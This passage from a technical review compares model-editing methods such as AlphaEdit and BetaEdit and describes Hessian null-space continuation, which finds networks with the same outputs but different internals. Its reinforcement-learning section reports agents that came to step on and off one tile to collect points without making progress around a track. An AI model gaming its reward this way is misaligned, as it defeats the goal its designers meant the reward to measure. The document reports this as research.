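The results for the original models closely match the published ones. Even for those models, scores on related facts fell, so the edits affected some other knowledge. The edited models also wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan found a probable fault in the text-generation code, but replacing it fixed only the unedited models' output, and they could not establish whether the editing itself caused the remaining incoherence.

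They attribute the failure on Gemma-2 to a normalisation step after the edited layer, which they argue invalidates the null-space calculation. However, if the edit does not change the layer's output on a stored input, it does not change the normalised output either. Normalisation could prevent the new fact from having its intended effect, but it cannot by itself undo the protection of stored inputs.

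Larger problems appear in longer runs. Liu and colleagues made edits one at a time and used a stricter test, which required the new answer to be the model's most likely one. A broken model scores close to zero on this test, whereas a model that chose randomly between the old and new answers would score about 50% on the first test.

| Model | Study | After 5,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
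| Llama-3-8B | Suresh and Hariharan | 49% | 69% |
| Llama-3-8B | Liu and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-J | Suresh and Hariharan | 48% | 98% |
| GPT-J | Liu and colleagues | 96% | 83% |

Both studies found that editing had failed on Llama-3-8B by 5,000 edits. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000. The results for GPT-J conflict. Its near-perfect score at 10,000 edits suggests that the low score at 5,000 was an evaluation error, a possibility that Suresh and Hariharan leave open.

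They also suggest that the null space may fill up at around 5,000 edits, but accumulated damage is a likelier explanation in Llama-3-8B, where 5,000 new inputs can span at most 5,000 of the 14,336 dimensions. Liu and colleagues measured this damage directly, as the change in the layer's outputs on the stored inputs. It grew steadily over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B and often exceeded the damage from MEMIT, which penalises changes to stored outputs but has no projector.

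Their own method, BetaEdit, combines the two approaches. It penalises the remaining damage and, every 1,000 edits, adds the inputs of earlier edits to the stored ones and recomputes the projector. After 10,000 edits, 73% of the edits still succeeded on Llama-3-8B and 86% on GPT-J. On Llama-3-8B, removing either the penalty or the recomputed projector reduced the success rate to zero by 5,000 edits. A projector can therefore help over long runs if it covers the facts the editor has added.

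Lyu and colleagues update the projector after every batch by removing the directions of the new inputs. They prove that, without a threshold, the updated projector excludes every input stored so far. This exact version would have limited capacity, because each independent new input uses up one direction. A matrix with 14,336 input dimensions could take at most 14,336 independent edits, even with no existing knowledge to protect.

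### Projection or small updates?

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, tested which part of AlphaEdit protects the model. In the layer of Llama-3-8B they examined, only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the default threshold. The projector therefore left more than 99% of the directions open to editing and was almost the identity matrix. When they removed the projector and kept the size penalty, edit success and scores on related facts hardly changed across most of the penalty range they tested.

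Changing the size penalty had a much larger effect. With a very weak penalty, edits became unstable and performance collapsed, but a stronger penalty restored performance. Lowering the eigenvalue threshold so that the projector removed more directions improved the scores on related facts, but fewer edits succeeded because the removed directions also carried information needed for the new facts.

These findings are compatible with the leakage measurements. If nearly all directions count as null, the projector blocks little of the damage, which then depends mainly on how large the updates are. The penalty on changes to earlier edits also matters. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, success after 2,000 edits was above 95% on all three models with such a penalty and zero without it. When they gave MEMIT the same kind of penalty, it succeeded on 87% of edits to Llama-3-8B after 5,000 edits,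 while AlphaEdit had failed completely by that point.

AlphaEdit still performs well at moderate scale. In Yang and colleagues' own comparison, it outperformed eleven other methods after 1,000 edits on each of three models. Their replacement, which penalises changes to each weight by how strongly it affects the model's predictions, improved the average score by only one to two and a half points. The evidence counts against the null-direction explanation more than against the method.

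### Following the curved set

Moving all of a network's weights together requires continual correction for curvature. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, start from trained parameters θ₀ and a fixed sample of inputs called the *probe set*. They define a *function-matching loss* as half the average squared difference between the network's outputs at θ and at θ₀. This loss is zero at θ₀ even if the network makes mistakes on its task. The Hessian of the loss at θ₀ therefore equals the Gauss–Newton matrix, and it has the same null directions as the network's Jacobian on the probe set.

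The method repeats three operations:

1. Take a small step along a flat direction, one whose curvature is below a set fraction of the largest curvature. The fraction ranges from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ across the experiments.
2. Take several gradient steps on the function-matching loss to bring the outputs back.
3. Recompute the flat directions at the new parameters, on a schedule or whenever the loss exceeds a ceiling.

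In the product model, a 10% step along (a, −b) from (2, ½) leads to (2.2, 0.45), where ab is 0.99. A small correction across the valley then moves the parameters to about (2.201, 0.454), where ab is 1 again. Recomputing the null direction there and repeating the process moves the parameters along the hyperbola ab = 1.

Huang and colleagues can also steer the network towards a goal, such as making its internal activations as different as possible from the originals. They multiply the component of the goal's gradient along each eigenvector by α/(λ + α), where λ is the curvature along that eigenvector and α is the curvature below which a direction counts as flat. This factor is one minus λ/(λ + α), the eigenvector's contribution to the effective dimension, so it keeps the part of the gradient that the probe set leaves undetermined.

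They match outputs instead of preserving the task loss because training stops before the slope of the task loss is exactly zero. In a worst-case test, 300 steps along flat directions of the task loss raised that loss about tenfold, while 300 steps with function matching kept it within 10% of its original value. When they followed the goal's gradient without projection, the network stopped working within a few dozen steps, despite the corrections.

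### Different networks with the same outputs

The smallest test used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry their activations forward. Each network had 64 hidden units and 4,611 parameters, and had to store the latest value on each of three on-off channels. The original networks held each of the eight possible combinations of values as a fixed pattern of activity. Moving the parameters in random flat directions eliminated these fixed patterns. The activity instead kept moving within eight separate regions, while the outputs stayed constant. In another run, the researchers steered the parameters towards values that made units removable, then deleted 53 of the 64 units without losing any accuracy.

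The curvatures in these networks fell smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap separating flat directions from the rest. With the threshold set at 10⁻⁷ of the largest curvature, 37% of the directions counted as flat, and at 10⁻³, 96% did.

Huang and colleagues then applied the method to a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, with 22 million parameters and 1,000 output scores. The 512 probe images impose at most 512,000 constraints, so at least 21 million directions are null for those images. They changed the network to reduce its highest similarity to the original across all pairs of layers, using a score that compares how two networks arrange the same images. Changing the length of the weight vector by only 1.3% made the network less similar to the original than any of seven other trained models, and even an untrained one, were. Its accuracy on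 ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point.

Such a change need not come from damage to the network, since random noise that reduced accuracy by the same amount left the similarity score above 0.98. Huang and colleagues suggest that separately trained models may arrive at similar representations because of the training method as well as the task. The experiment partly supports this by showing that the outputs do not require one particular representation, but it does not identify why training tends to produce the usual ones.

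How much of the behaviour survives depends on what they hold fixed. In a further experiment with 512 labelled images, they compared three choices after the similarity score had fallen by 0.6:

| Held fixed | Constraints | Images with the same top prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All scores for each image | 512,000 | 99.3% |
| The loss on each image | 512 | 87.5% |
| The average loss | 1 | 79.3% |

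With the average loss fixed, the network can make new mistakes on some images if it does better on others.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and its total reward is also a single number. Huang and colleagues searched for agents that behaved differently but earned about the same reward. One task was a boat race on a small grid, where the agent earns points for entering arrow tiles in the clockwise direction. They trained ten agents on progress around the track, then moved their parameters along directions that preserved the points. Three of the ten ended up stepping on and off a single tile, which earned points without any net progress around the track, the goal that the points were meant to measure.

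### Width, classes and the size of the probe set

Huang and colleagues also measured how the share of flat directions varies with network width and the number of classes. They trained 75 convolutional networks of five widths on between 7 and 100 classes from CIFAR-100, and used 512 of each network's training images as the probe set. They counted a direction as flat if a step along it of 1% of the weight vector's length raised the function-matching loss by no more than a fixed threshold. The share rose with width and fell with the number of classes at every threshold they tried.

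The rank bound predicts the same pattern, because wider networks have more parameters and each additional class adds 512 constraints. The table gives the bound for the smallest and largest networks, first for the probe set and then for all 300 training images per class.

| Width | Classes | Parameters | Null share guaranteed, probe set | Null share guaranteed, all training images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
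| 16 | 7 | 75,703 | 95% | 81% |
| 16 | 100 | 81,748 | 37% | none |
| 96 | 7 | 2,673,703 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 96 | 100 | 2,709,508 | 98% | none |

The measured trend is weak evidence that harder tasks have fewer solutions, because the number of outputs grew with the difficulty. The curvature per output along the directions that the method followed is more informative, and it also rose with the number of classes and fell with width.

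With 100 classes, even the widest network has fewer parameters than the full training set has constraints. The bound guarantees that 98% of that network's directions are null for the 512 probe images, but not that any are null for the other 29,488 training images.

### Inputs outside the stored set

Editing a layer and moving along the curved set both preserve the model's outputs on the inputs used to compute the flat directions, up to the threshold and the remaining error. On other inputs, the change in output depends on how much those inputs vary along the directions of the edit, as in the formula for the test error of an exact fit.

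For the vision transformer, the edits preserved predictions well beyond the 512 probe images. The edited networks agreed with the original about as often as networks that had repeated its last stage of training with a different random seed, possibly because the weights moved very little and the walks aimed to change internal activations, not predictions. A second set of walks, steered by a different similarity score, preserved predictions less well. Those networks gave the original's top prediction on about 85% of ordinary ImageNet images but only about 60% of sketches. In a separate test, larger probe sets better preserved accuracy on new images.

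Rewording a question can take it outside the protected set. Many model-editing methods use the inverse of the input covariance, which favours updates in directions where stored inputs vary little. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) edited several facts about the same subject in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then asked about them in different words. The rewording barely changed the input to the edited layer, but the inverse covariance magnified the difference. The output moved by 26.1 on average, more than the 23.3 it could move without losing the new answers. Without the inverse covariance, it moved by 17.4.

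They argue that the covariance is unnecessary because inputs for different subjects are almost at right angles anyway, with an average cosine of about 0.04 in one comparison. That may be true for a small number of edits, but small overlaps can add up over thousands. BetaEdit failed on Llama-3-8B within 5,000 edits when its penalty on stored inputs was zero.

Changing a model in this way can also improve its behaviour on new inputs. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, a simulated fly had to find the source of an odour in a steady wind. The original agent surged into the odour plume, while an alternative that earned a similar reward followed the plume's edge. When the wind changed direction partway through, the alternative reached the source more than twice as often as the original.
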